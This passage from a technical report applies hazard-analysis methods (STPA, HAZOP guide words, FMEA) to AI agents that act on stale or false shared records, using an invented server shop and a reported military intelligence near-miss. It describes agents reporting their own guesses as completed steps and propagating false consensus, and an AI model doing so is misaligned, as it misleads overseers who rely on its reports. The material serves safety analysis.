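Deleting every unsupported fact is also risky, because a true fact may have only one source. For example, the only row that mentions the shop's order records would have no support from anyone else's notes, so ReGround could delete it. The remaining record would contain nothing false but would lack the one warning that matters. It would be safer to keep such a fact, mark it as unconfirmed, and have someone check it before an agent does anything irreversible.

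### How an error spreads from agent to agent

Once a false claim is in the record, later agents can make it look better supported than it was. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses hypothetical cases to show how this can happen within a single organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote it for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation.

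In one example, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent orders materials for that number. A planning agent then sees both the forecast and the incoming materials, and reorganises the factory. The materials appear to confirm the forecast, but they were ordered only because of it. To spot this, the planning agent would need to know why the purchasing agent ordered them.

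Agents often leave out uncertainty when they pass information on. Reid and colleagues point out that ordinary language conveys poorly how sure an agent is. In another of their cases, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent takes this to mean "repaired" and announces that people can use power normally again. The surge in demand then overloads the substation. The original message was accurate, so a check for errors would have found none. Stating the load the substation could carry would have made the mistake less likely.

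Agents may also fill in missing details without telling anyone. An agent told only to "set the counter" may choose the counter and the value itself instead of asking, then report its guess as a completed step. Anyone who reads that report sees a definite value and has no reason to suspect that the agent guessed it.

False consensus is harder to detect, because agreement normally counts as evidence. Reid and colleagues distinguish two ways it can arise. In the first, agents influence one another. One states a claim confidently, another agrees, and each agreement puts more pressure on the rest. The whole group can end up supporting a claim that no agent was very sure of at the start. In the second, agents built on the same model make the same mistake without communicating, because they share its blind spots. Using models from different companies helps only partly, because those models often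 learned from much of the same text.

Agreement among agents can be weak evidence that their answer is correct, as the OffQuery results show. To check their false material, Wan and colleagues gave the false shared text to a single GPT-4o model, which then answered 20.2% of questions correctly in the first medical set and 5.3% in the second. When seven or eight GPT-4o agents voted on the answer, the scores were only slightly higher, at 23.2% and 8.0%. The likely reason is that nearly all of the agents had read the same false text and drawn the same conclusion. The experiment can't show how much of the agreement came from the shared text and how much from the shared model.

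Discussion did much better than voting in these two sets. The standard groups scored 66.9% and 62.7% with the same model, although their shared text also contained false information. A discussion can bring out a laboratory result that only one agent has seen, whereas a vote just counts conclusions. Communication between agents can therefore correct the answer as well as spread errors, even if it leaves much of the record wrong.

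The arrangement of the agents made less difference. Wan and colleagues also had GPT-4o agents pass information along a chain or through a tree. In the two medical sets, the record's score was 27 to 29% in the standard groups and 32 to 34% in the chains and trees. The agents still named the bad source about as often as they would have by guessing.

### The ship that wasn't carrying nuclear parts

A claim can lose its origin among people too, as an incident in the US military shows. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report contained a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, which nearly led armed US personnel to board the ship.

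Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* relays CNN's account of how the claim arose. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

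That second step hid the claim's origin. The analyst knew that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion, but commanders received a report that was "formatted like any other", as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* puts it, and treated it as accurate. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) adds that military officials trust reports of this kind. The format normally suggests that an analyst has weighed the evidence, much as a recent date suggests that somebody has checked a row, but in both cases nobody had made the check.

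People made every decision in this chain. The analyst chose to send the report, and commanders prepared the operation. Just before it was due to begin, other officials looked into the report and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation when military aircraft were already in the air. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while the other accounts attribute it to the chatbot.

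The chatbot hallucinated its conclusion, which became false shared information when the analyst distributed it. After that, having a better model read the report would not necessarily have helped, because the report itself gave the wrong cargo and someone had to check the evidence behind it.

The account rests on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and that there is no single set of rules for verifying what those tools produce. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before.

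## How does STPA trace a harmful action back to bad information?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that a controller can do everything right and still cause harm if it has false beliefs about what it controls. In the handbook by Leveson and Thomas, a controller is anything that gives commands to something else and receives feedback about its state, such as a pilot, a manager or a program. Its process model is the set of beliefs it uses to choose the next command, for example that the runway is empty or that the car is in park.

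The handbook describes a 2012 accident in Moscow in which an aircraft's software and its pilots both had wrong process models. The aircraft, a Tupolev, touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the software's model still had the aircraft in the air, so the software kept the thrust reversers closed, as it should in flight. The pilots assumed that the reversers had opened as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment.

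STPA treats safety as a problem of control, and looks for commands that would be harmful and the reasons a controller might give them. It takes this approach because older methods work poorly when every part of a system does its job and the harm comes from how the parts affect one another. Those methods usually divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works for many electromechanical systems, whose parts fail more or less independently.

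An agent fits this scheme well. A tool call that changes something is a command, its result is feedback, and a wrong table row can put a false belief into the process model. In ordinary software, an engineer can find the variable that records whether the aircraft has landed, but a language model has no such variable for server 7, because its next command depends on the whole prompt and on its training. Its "beliefs" may not even be consistent. Chao and colleagues found that a model can answer a direct question correctly and still fail to use that answer. An analyst should therefore infer the agent's process model from its commands rather than rely on its answers to questions.

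### Losses, hazards and the control diagram

The first step of STPA is to list losses and hazards. Those of the invented shop now get numbers:

- L-1: Customers cannot buy.
- L-2: The shop loses order records for good.
- H-1: The shop lacks a working server that it needs [L-1].
- H-2: The shop lacks data that it still needs [L-2].

The brackets link each hazard to a loss. Later findings have similar links, so the analyst can see which loss each command could cause.

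The second step is to draw a diagram of commands and feedback, which the handbook calls a control structure. Commands point down and feedback points up:

```
                     Manager
        requests      |   ^     final messages
                      v   |
                      Agent
   restart_server,    |   ^     read_status results,
   delete_server      v   |     rows of the status table
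                     Servers
```

The `read_status` call is on the feedback side because it changes nothing. To check whether the feedback is sufficient, the analyst lists what the agent is responsible for, what it must know to do that job, and where it could learn it:

| Responsibility | What the agent must know | Available feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Restart servers that have stopped working | Whether the server is running | `read_status` |
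| Delete only servers that nobody uses | Whether customers still use the server | A table row |
| Keep the data that the shop needs | What is on the disk, and whether a backup exists | None |

Analysts can find the design flaws in the last two rows before examining any harmful commands. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* shows a four-box diagram of a real Google system. As soon as the team had drawn it, they noticed that one controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions.

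Leveson and Thomas advise against labeling an arrow just "status". In the shop, the `read_status` tool reports whether a server is running, while the status table records whether staff have retired it. A retired server can still be running, and a server in use can be briefly down. If both arrows had the same label, an analyst could easily mistake one for a check on the other.

### Adding the shared table to the diagram

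The diagram above shows table rows as if they came straight from the servers. In fact, someone observes a server or guesses its state, writes a row, and perhaps copies it elsewhere before the agent reads it. The table needs its own box, with four kinds of detail:

| Add to the diagram | In the shop | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Every writer | Staff, a monitoring program, other agents | Did the writer check the server or infer its state? |
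| Every copy | A nightly summary, the agent's saved notes, its prompt | Which copies change when someone corrects the table? |
| Every delay | From check to row, from row to copy, from reading to deletion | How old can the information be when the agent acts? |
| Every agent that both reads and writes | The clean-up agent updates the table after each job | Could the agent be reading its own earlier claim? |

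Delays add up, but the date on a copy may show only the time since the copy was made. Suppose that staff check server 3 at 9:00 on Monday and write the row at 11:00. A program copies the row into a summary at 1:00 on Tuesday. The agent reads the summary at 8:00 and deletes the server at 8:40. By then the information is 23 hours and 40 minutes old, but the summary's date makes it look only 7 hours and 40 minutes old. Hu and Ramachandran's results suggest that an agent may well prefer a recent-looking copy to an older but more reliable record.

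The prompt counts as a copy because it doesn't change when the table does, and in a long job it could be hours old.

Agents that both read and write a record can create a closed loop. If the clean-up agent writes "server 7 probably retired", another agent may shorten this to "server 7 retired" in a summary. The clean-up agent then reads the summary, which looks like independent confirmation. The diagram shows this as a circle of arrows between the agents and the table, with no arrow up from the server. Every such loop needs at least one fresh observation from outside the loop.

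According to the handbook, an arrow shows only that a path for information exists, and the information may still be wrong, late or missing. The next two steps examine those possibilities.

### Four types of unsafe command

In the third step, the analyst asks when each command would lead to a hazard. The controller can cause a hazard in four ways: it doesn't give a command that the situation requires, gives one that does harm, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops one too soon or holds it too long.

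| Type | `restart_server` | `delete_server` |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The server has frozen, but the table lists it as healthy [H-1] | No hazard from the list |
| Given | The server is in the middle of saving an order [H-2] | The server is still in use [H-1] or holds the only copy of the orders [H-2] |
| Wrong time or order | The agent waits for an hour after the server freezes [H-1] | A backup has not finished [H-2] |
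| Stopped too soon or held too long | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A reviewer could easily miss the withheld restart, because the agent's log contains no call for it. The agent read "healthy" and did nothing while customers couldn't buy. A reviewer who looks only for bad deletions would probably think the agent had behaved well.

The agent can also do harm when its information about the server is true but incomplete for the decision. Staff may have retired server 7, and a log may correctly record that a backup has begun. If the agent deletes the server before the backup finishes, the shop loses whatever the program had not yet copied.

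Not deleting a server causes neither hazard because an unneeded server only costs money. If the shop added a leak of customer data to its losses, failing to delete a server would belong in the table, because an abandoned server that no longer receives security updates could be a serious problem.

The last type fits commands that stay in force until someone ends them. Restarting and deleting are one-off calls, so the agent can't hold them too long. A deletion's permanent effect makes it more severe but doesn't make the command last longer. Suppose the shop adds a tool called `divert_traffic`, which sends customers to other servers until the agent cancels it. If the agent cancels too soon, customers reach a server that is still starting up. If it never cancels, the other servers may become overloaded. Bad information could cause either mistake, for example if one session starts the diversion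 and the next never reads the note about it. Temporary access rights and spending limits are commands of the same kind.

### Four routes to the same deletion

In the fourth step, the analyst works out why a controller might give an unsafe command. The results are loss scenarios. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article that the computing association USENIX published, sort them into four classes:

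1. The controller makes a wrong decision.
2. The controller receives wrong feedback, or none.
3. The command never reaches the thing that it should control.
4. The thing under control responds wrongly.

The first two classes help to explain why the agent might delete server 7 while customers are using it:

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| An old row | Staff put server 7 back into service yesterday, but nobody changed "retired" in the table |
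| A misread row | The row reads "server 1 retired, server 7 takes over", and the agent takes server 7 to be the retired one |
| Missing feedback after a call | The agent deletes the old server 7, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. Staff set up a new server under the same name. The agent repeats the call and deletes the new one |
| Another agent's guess | An agent found no recent notes about server 7 and wrote "retired" |

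All four cases end in the same command but need different fixes. Better upkeep of the table would help with the old row, and a rule against recording guesses as facts would help with the last case. Neither would prevent the misreading, because the row is correct in that case. The repeated call needs a different fix, such as an identification number that the shop never reuses.

In the fourth class, harm can occur even when the agent makes no mistake. For example, the agent correctly asks to delete server 17, but the deletion tool looks up the machine in its own outdated list and removes server 7. An analyst who examined only the agent's prompt would miss this because the outdated list is inside the tool.

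Asking why more than once helps to find the underlying cause. The old row misled the agent because nobody had updated it, and the shop had never assigned anyone to do so. Agents are unlikely to take on this job unasked, as Mehtiyev and colleagues found with outdated instruction files.

### From a scenario to a testable rule

Each unsafe command becomes a safety constraint when the analyst inverts it: the agent must not delete a server that is in use. This is correct but too vague to test, since "in use" could mean several things. A more precise version requires a live reading of customer traffic:

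Allow deletion only if traffic = 0 and time of deletion − time of reading ≤ 60 seconds.

An engineer can check this rule with four tests. A zero reading that is 59 seconds old should allow the deletion. A zero reading that is 61 seconds old, a reading above zero, and a missing reading should each block it. Software around the tool can enforce the rule even when the agent has concluded that the server is retired.

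The rule would stop the deletion in all four scenarios in the table if server 7 was receiving traffic when the agent took the reading. The agent must take a new reading before every attempt, or the rule could fail to stop the repeated call. The rule might not help if the deletion tool confuses servers 7 and 17, because the reading for server 17 would correctly show zero.

Both numbers need a justification. Sixty seconds is too long if staff can return a server to service in twenty. Zero traffic may also mean little at four in the morning, or on a server that only prepares invoices at the end of each month. The shop could measure traffic over a longer period, but even a month without traffic would not show that nobody needs the data.

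The other unsafe commands need their own constraints. Before any deletion, a backup on another machine must have finished after the disk last changed, and someone must have restored a sample from that backup. If a server fails live checks for two minutes, the agent must restart it or alert a person, regardless of what the table contains.

New constraints can also bring new hazards. The shop now relies on the traffic meter for information, so the analyst must add it to the diagram and repeat the steps. If the meter broke and reported zero traffic for every server, the rule would allow any of them to be deleted.

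### Google's quota outage

A false usage reading caused a significant outage at Google in 2021. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. A program that Falzone and Treynor Sloss call the "rightsizer" lowers a service's quota if the service consistently uses less than its quota. The obvious unsafe command is one that cuts the quota below what the service needs.

Engineers had put a lot of work into how the rightsizer calculated new quotas, but they understood its feedback on current usage less well. Several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic produced the usage figure. In 2021, this figure was far too low for a critical service, so the rightsizer, working as designed, set a new quota well below what the service needed.

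As a safeguard, Google held the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in. This could work only if someone knew about the pending change, and nobody received a notice of it. The hazard lasted for weeks, and then the reduction took effect and caused the outage. Holthaus describes what appears to be the same incident, with a delay of 30 days, and adds that no engineer was monitoring the signs of the coming change.

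The rightsizer was ordinary software with a fixed rule, and it made the same kind of mistake as an agent that deletes a server because of an old row. The case also supports Holthaus's wider observation that when he and his colleagues introduce STPA to a team, they frequently find missing or inadequate feedback, because developers tend to think much more about commands.

The outage is weaker evidence that STPA predicts accidents. Falzone and Treynor Sloss present the false reading as a scenario that "quickly jumped out" during the analysis, but they don't make clear whether the engineers already knew about the outage, which would have made the cause much easier to find.

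### What Google's pilot cost and found

Google also piloted STPA, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, which cites a 2021 report by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects whose discovery before launch "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

If the estimate is right, the effort was worthwhile, since even two engineers working full-time would have spent only ten person-months on it. But the estimate is a judgement about what would have happened, and John Thomas, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote the handbook. The figure also doesn't show how many of those defects the same two engineers would have found in an ordinary design review.

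Google later used the method more widely. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say each analysis takes "engineer-weeks" and report hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems. Engineers fixed these with quick patches and planned redesign before any caused an outage. We can't tell from this count how many would otherwise have caused one.

Training was harder than the analysis. Google began in 2021 with a class of 40 employees, who found the usual spacecraft and aircraft examples interesting but remote from their work, so the instructors switched to examples from Google's own software. In an early course on diagrams, each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each to give useful advice. Only about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop attended. Most attendees said they liked it but did not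 go on to analyse their own systems. Holthaus, who reports these problems, remains a strong advocate of the method.

### Applications to language-model software

An early application of STPA came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) examined a proposed system for answering military planners' questions about orders of over 100 pages. The system would search the orders and pass relevant passages to a language model. The loss to be avoided was a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard that could lead to it was a wrong answer.

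Schulker lists 17 unsafe actions. Four concern the search, which may return nothing, miss relevant records, return irrelevant ones, or return results too late. Others include the model giving a non-factual answer and a person failing to check the output. He then compared the list with the measures researchers commonly use to test language models. Some measures were unrelated to the losses, and none suited the risks to information security.

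The list has no entry for a record that is relevant and arrives on time but is out of date. A planner could ask where a unit is stationed and receive last week's order, although a newer one has moved the unit. The entry for non-factual answers would cover the result, but an engineer might respond to it by replacing the model instead of looking for the old order. The list for a system that relies on shared records should include "returns a record that no longer applies" as a separate entry.

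In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied STPA to a much more ordinary product, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of people the app might affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They merged the hazards into 50 and designed protections for three of them. The model generated 10 to 15 designs for each hazard, and the researchers chose among these and revised them.

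Fifty hazards is several times the seven to ten that the handbook recommends, and some of them don't fit its definition of a hazard. One, that the system lacks a central dashboard, describes a missing remedy instead of a dangerous state. A more useful one is that the system recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. The app takes its trail data from an outside service, so this could happen if the service hasn't yet recorded a trail closure.

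The later steps also improved the design. Hong and colleagues first planned a dashboard for an operator to watch. When they asked how this could go wrong, they realised that the operator might not look at it, or might stop paying attention after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator. These changes seem sensible given that warnings at Google went unread. The study is a worked example, and Hong and colleagues did not measure whether the new design prevented any harm.

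### Cost, judgement and evidence

The usual objection to STPA is that it takes too long. Each command adds four cells to fill, so the two commands in the shop produced eight, and a system with 50 commands would have 200. The analyst must then work out why commands might go wrong, and each unsafe command can have several scenarios. Hong and colleagues say their own analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support.

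*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* offers several replies. A team can start with its worst loss and examine only the commands that could cause it. When the system changes, the team can reuse much of the diagram. Fixing a flaw early is also usually cheaper than fixing it after launch. Someone who already works in system safety can learn the method in a few weeks. These points are reasonable, but Google's experience suggests that a few weeks is optimistic for ordinary software teams. Holthaus found that people need time and expert guidance before they can draw useful diagrams.

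Language models can do some of the routine work. In the trail example, GPT-4o went through all the losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type. A model must either fill each slot with an unsafe command or explain why the type does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping the dull slots, but the slots cover only the controllers and commands it listed earlier. If it left out the program that writes the shop's nightly summary, the table will look complete even though that program is missing.

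The results also depend on the analyst. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design and counted how many of the team's 29 safety principles appeared in the output. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair of models recovered 15. The count relied on matching words, so it is only weak evidence of the quality of the analysis. Still, the gap is large for two analyses of the same design with the same method.

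Even measuring agreement between analysts is difficult. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models when they had only given the same controllers different names. Comparing meanings instead of shared words raised the measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe commands and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points. Two human analysts might likewise describe the same flaw in quite different words.

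*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* answers the charge of subjectivity by pointing out that numerical methods need data, which are scarce for new and severe risks. This is a fair defence of using judgement, but analysts' judgements will still differ. Two people could analyse the shop separately, compare their diagrams, and investigate any writer or copy that appears in only one.

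The evidence that STPA beats other methods is thinner than its advocates suggest. According to the handbook, STPA found all the causes that traditional methods found in every comparison, plus many more, and took much less time. The only support it cites is presentations at STPA workshops at MIT, where Leveson works. The applications at Google, at the Software Engineering Institute and by Hong and colleagues don't show whether STPA is better, because none reports a second team using another method on the same system for the same number of hours.

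The handbook mentions some more convincing comparisons, in which the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only those using STPA found its cause. A company could run a small version of this test with its own agents by choosing a past incident and giving two similar teams the design as it was beforehand. One team would use STPA and the other would hold an ordinary review, with equal time for both. The company could then compare how many real flaws and false alarms each team reported, and whether each team identified the bad information behind the incident.

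## What do guide words and failure tables find that STPA may miss?

An analyst using STPA starts from commands and examines the information behind them only in the last step. The prompts in that step are broad: the feedback may be wrong or missing. Two older methods offer more detailed prompts. A team doing a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines each flow of material or information, while an analyst doing failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines each component.

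### Guide words for pipes and for software

Engineers at the chemical company ICI devised HAZOP in the mid-1960s to check designs for new plants. Pumfrey (1999) describes how it works in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*. About six people meet, including the designers, the engineers who will install and run the plant, and at least one outside expert. They pick a pipe and list the properties that matter, such as flow rate, pressure and temperature. They apply a fixed list of guide words to each property: none, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. Each combination suggests a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes and effects. If a deviation has both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect, they consider changing the design.

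In one example, the team applies the guide word "none" to a pipe that carries hydrocarbon to a reactor. Storage could run out or the pump could fail. Either would cut off the reactor's feed, and polymer would form in the heat exchanger. The team recommends a low-level alarm on the settling tank, which covers both causes.

The list for chemical plants has no words for time, but a correct piece of information can do harm if it arrives a day late. Pumfrey adapted HAZOP for software in the 1990s under the name SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). It has five guide words:

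- Omission: the information never arrives.
- Commission: information arrives when none should.
- Early: it arrives too soon, either by the clock or relative to another event.
- Late: it arrives after the reader needed it.
- Value: it arrives on time but is wrong.

A stale entry often begins as an omission. Pumfrey describes a type of shared store that programs can read at any time. If the program that writes to it stops, the readers keep using the old data without waiting for an update. They may then produce a result that is correct for that data but no longer matches the real world. An analyst who looks only at the reader would see a wrong value, but applying the guide words to the writer as well would reveal the missed update that caused it.

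### Eight deviations of one row

In the invented shop, the agent reads the status row for server 7 before it decides which servers to delete. The table below applies SHARD's five guide words and then three from HAZOP to this flow. The last column gives a check that could reveal each problem, whether or not the shop carries it out.

| Guide word | Deviation | What the agent would probably do | How anyone could notice |
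|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The table has no row for server 7 | Leave it running, even if nobody uses it | Compare the table with the list of machines the shop pays for |
| Commission | Another agent adds a second row for server 7, based on a guess | Follow the newer row | Search for duplicate rows |
| Early | Staff write "retired" on Friday but won't move the customers until Monday | Delete a server in use | Measure traffic |
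| Late | Staff return the server to service but update the row a day later | Delete a server in use | Measure traffic |
| Value | Staff retired server 1 but typed "7" | Delete a server in use | Measure traffic |
| Part of | The row omits that the disk holds the only copy of the orders | Delete the orders | Inspect the disk |
| As well as | The row includes a note meant for another server: "no backup needed" | Skip the backup | Ask who wrote the note |
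| Other than | Staff use "retired" for a server that takes no new customers; the agent takes it to mean "safe to delete" | Delete a server that staff still need for refunds | Ask the staff what the word means |

One traffic reading could reveal three of the eight deviations, which is a good reason to have it, but it could not reveal the missing remark about the orders.

In the first draft of the guide words, Pumfrey marked "early" as not applicable to a shared store, since readers take whatever is there. But the word is useful for a table that people maintain, because someone may record a planned change as if it had already happened.

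The deviation in the last row is the easiest to overlook. "More" and "less" apply to quantities, and "retired" is not a quantity. The "retired" entry also arrives on time and is true by the staff's own definition, so a team could go through all five SHARD words without finding a fault. The power-grid agent that reported a substation as "stable" caused trouble in the same way. "Other than" can lead a team to such a problem, but Pumfrey cautions that it is a catch-all and needs careful interpretation. For records written in ordinary language, a team could sensibly add a guide word such as "misread" and ask how a reader might understand each important term differently.

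Adding a guide word fits the method. In one trial, Pumfrey's team began with a detailed table of guide words tailored to the design. They spent much of their time revising it and concluded that they would have preferred a few general words. They thought guide words were most useful for starting a discussion.

The number of questions grows quickly. In another of Pumfrey's trials, two researchers examined a computer-assisted braking system and recorded 73 deviations on nine flows. The work took about 300 person-hours, including redesigning the system and repeating much of the analysis. Pumfrey found that working backwards from the outputs saves effort, because a flow needs little attention if it feeds only outputs whose errors could do no harm. This shortcut is less reliable for an agent, because any text in its prompt may influence any of its commands.

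### Properties that a record can lose

*Data Safety Guidance* (2026) approaches the same problem by starting with the data. Published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of safety engineers, it lists 24 properties of data and treats the loss of any of them as a possible hazard. Whether a property is lost depends on how the data is used.

Three of the properties correspond to the three kinds of bad information. Stale information lacks timeliness, incomplete information lacks completeness, and false information lacks integrity, which SCSC defines as being correct, true and unaltered. Several others suggest problems that the guide words could easily miss:

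| Property | What it requires | How the shop could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Everyone uses the same units and conventions | Two teams use "retired" differently |
| Traceability | Someone can link the data to their source | Nobody can tell who wrote "retired", or why |
| Suppression | Data that nobody should use again stay out of use | A search returns last year's copy of the table |
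| Clarity | Those who need the data can tell that they exist | A correction is in a document that the agent never finds |
| "Goldilocks" | There is neither too much data nor too little | The current row is buried among hundreds of old ones |

Without traceability, the row may still be correct, but there is one less way to find an error in it. The last property matters for agents because a model can get worse at using the latest statement when a search returns more text around it, as Poikarayil and colleagues found.

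SCSC added the Goldilocks property after experience with real systems. In one, a faulty transmitter filled a data link with random noise. The receivers had error checks, but their designers had expected only occasional errors. With so much noise, several messages per second passed the checks by chance. A shop could have a similar problem if its row checks caught most human typing errors and it then let an agent add thousands of guesses overnight.

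Lists of words and properties don't guarantee a complete analysis. In a 2020 HAZOP based on guide words from SCSC's guidance, the facilitator realised the team had missed some failures. The system would detect bad data and reject them, but nobody had considered what would happen if it kept doing so for a long time. The same question applies to the shop's rule that blocks deletion when there is no traffic reading. If the reading is missing for an hour, the rule is a minor nuisance, but after a month staff may be tempted to switch it off.

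The properties in the SCSC guidance apply to an outdated status row whether a person, a fixed program or an agent reads it, because the row is a problem with data. SCSC did not design the guidance around agents. In an earlier edition, it put most of the known hazards of language-model systems outside the guidance's scope, because those hazards arose from the algorithm, the wider system or society.

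### Failure tables

An FMEA starts with the parts of a system and the known ways each part can fail, called failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst works out the effects and usually records the causes and how someone could detect the failure. Some versions add a ranking score called the risk priority number. Pumfrey gives the example of a car's speed sensor. If the sensor sends no signal, the car's computer calculates a speed of zero. An electronic gearbox may then select too low a gear, which could lock the wheels.

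An FMEA of the shop would include parts that an analysis of the status row alone would leave out:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_status` | Reports "idle" when it can't reach the server | The programmer treated a timeout as an answer | The agent deletes a working server | Test the tool with the network disconnected |
| Summary program | Stops, but leaves yesterday's summary in place | The disk is full | The agent relies on old rows | Check when the program last ran |
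| Backup program | Reports success after saving an empty file | Someone moved the order folder | The shop loses the orders when the agent deletes the server | Restore a sample |
| Agent | Confuses servers 1 and 7 | The row mentions both | The agent deletes the wrong server | Compare the command with the row |

The first and third failures are especially dangerous because the agent may do everything its instructions require. It checks the server and makes a backup before deleting, but the results of both precautions are wrong.

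The name FMEA covers a large family of methods, and Pumfrey cites a bibliography with around 50 procedures and standards. Leveson has argued that FMEA is a method for assessing reliability and doesn't belong in safety work. Pumfrey accepts this for some versions but not for those whose users trace each failure to a danger. Still, an analyst who lists only failures will miss some problems. If staff and the agent understand "retired" differently, for example, no component has failed, so the table has no row for the problem.

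### AI-FMEA

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, try to close this gap with a version called AI-FMEA. In their example, every part seems to work, but a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. To cover such cases, they look for failures at four levels: the technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents together with its governance.

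Their summary table has twelve failure modes. These three bear most directly on shared information:

| Failure mode | Typical causes | Signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Timeouts, or a change in the tool's interface | More tool errors, or longer runs | Monitoring, and automatic cut-offs |
| Poisoned or "zombie" memory | A store in which entries never expire and conflicts stay unresolved | The agent reuses old entries or repeats unsupported claims | Filters on new entries, expiry, and a veto on contradictions |
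| Loss of information between agents | Summaries and free-form messages | Important facts disappear as agents pass work on | Structured messages that include excerpts from the source |

For the shop, these rows are a helpful starting list, since an ordinary FMEA might treat the agent as a single component and record only that it "gives a wrong answer". The analyst still has to work out the effects, because the summary table has no column for them and an old memory entry may cause anything from a wrong count to the loss of all the orders. Some of the signs are also hard to use. For example, someone can notice that an agent has reused an old entry only if they already know the entry is old.

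The evidence on how information gets lost is mixed too. Pan and colleagues warn that agents working in a chain can degrade evidence by summarising it repeatedly. But in Wan and colleagues' medical cases, agents arranged in chains and trees kept slightly better records than the standard groups. An analyst should therefore test for this failure mode in the particular system. The case studies that accompany AI-FMEA don't resolve this, because they concern self-driving cars, an image classifier and errors in machine perception. None compares AI-FMEA with another method on language-model agents.

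### When the other agent belongs to someone else

An analyst may be unable to apply some of the controls in a failure table. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts deployments by the rules that bind the agents. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated system, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. In an open environment, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents. For each risk, the report identifies who can act.

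This is a useful column to add to any of the tables above. Suppose the shop rents server 7 from a hosting company, whose agent reports it as "retired". The company may mean only that it no longer offers that model to new customers. If the shop ran both agents, it could define the word once and change both sets of instructions. With a supplier, it has to agree on a definition in advance or check each report itself, and with an unknown agent on the internet, it can only check each report.

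Reid and colleagues expect new failures in federated systems when the organisations' interests diverge. For example, a hosting company that pays a penalty for every hour of downtime has a reason to delay reporting that a server has stopped. Guide words would prompt the analyst to consider a late report, but would not reveal that the sender gains from the delay.

The framework covers a selection of risks and focuses on interactions between agents. The incidents at Meta and Amazon, in which a person acted on an AI tool's advice, fall outside that focus. An analyst would need another method to examine the person's role.

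### The methods side by side

Guide words are most thorough for individual flows, FMEA for components, and STPA for interactions. The comparison below rates how likely each method is to expose four problems in the shop. Nobody has measured these likelihoods, so the ratings are judgements based on how the methods work.

| Problem | Guide words | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_status` reports "idle" after a timeout | Likely, as a wrong value | Very likely, as a tool failure | Possible, as a cause of wrong feedback |
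| "Retired" has two meanings | Likely, if the team adds "misread" | Unlikely, since nothing has failed | Possible, as a wrong belief |
| A frozen server stays down because its row says "healthy" | Possible, as an effect of a late update | Possible, as an effect of an old row | Very likely, as a withheld command |
| An agent takes its own earlier guess for confirmation | Unlikely, since each message looks normal | Unlikely, since each part works | Likely, as a loop in the diagram |

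*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes both FMEA and STPA among the tools for working out how AI could cause harm. A company can use both, but a small one may not have time to.

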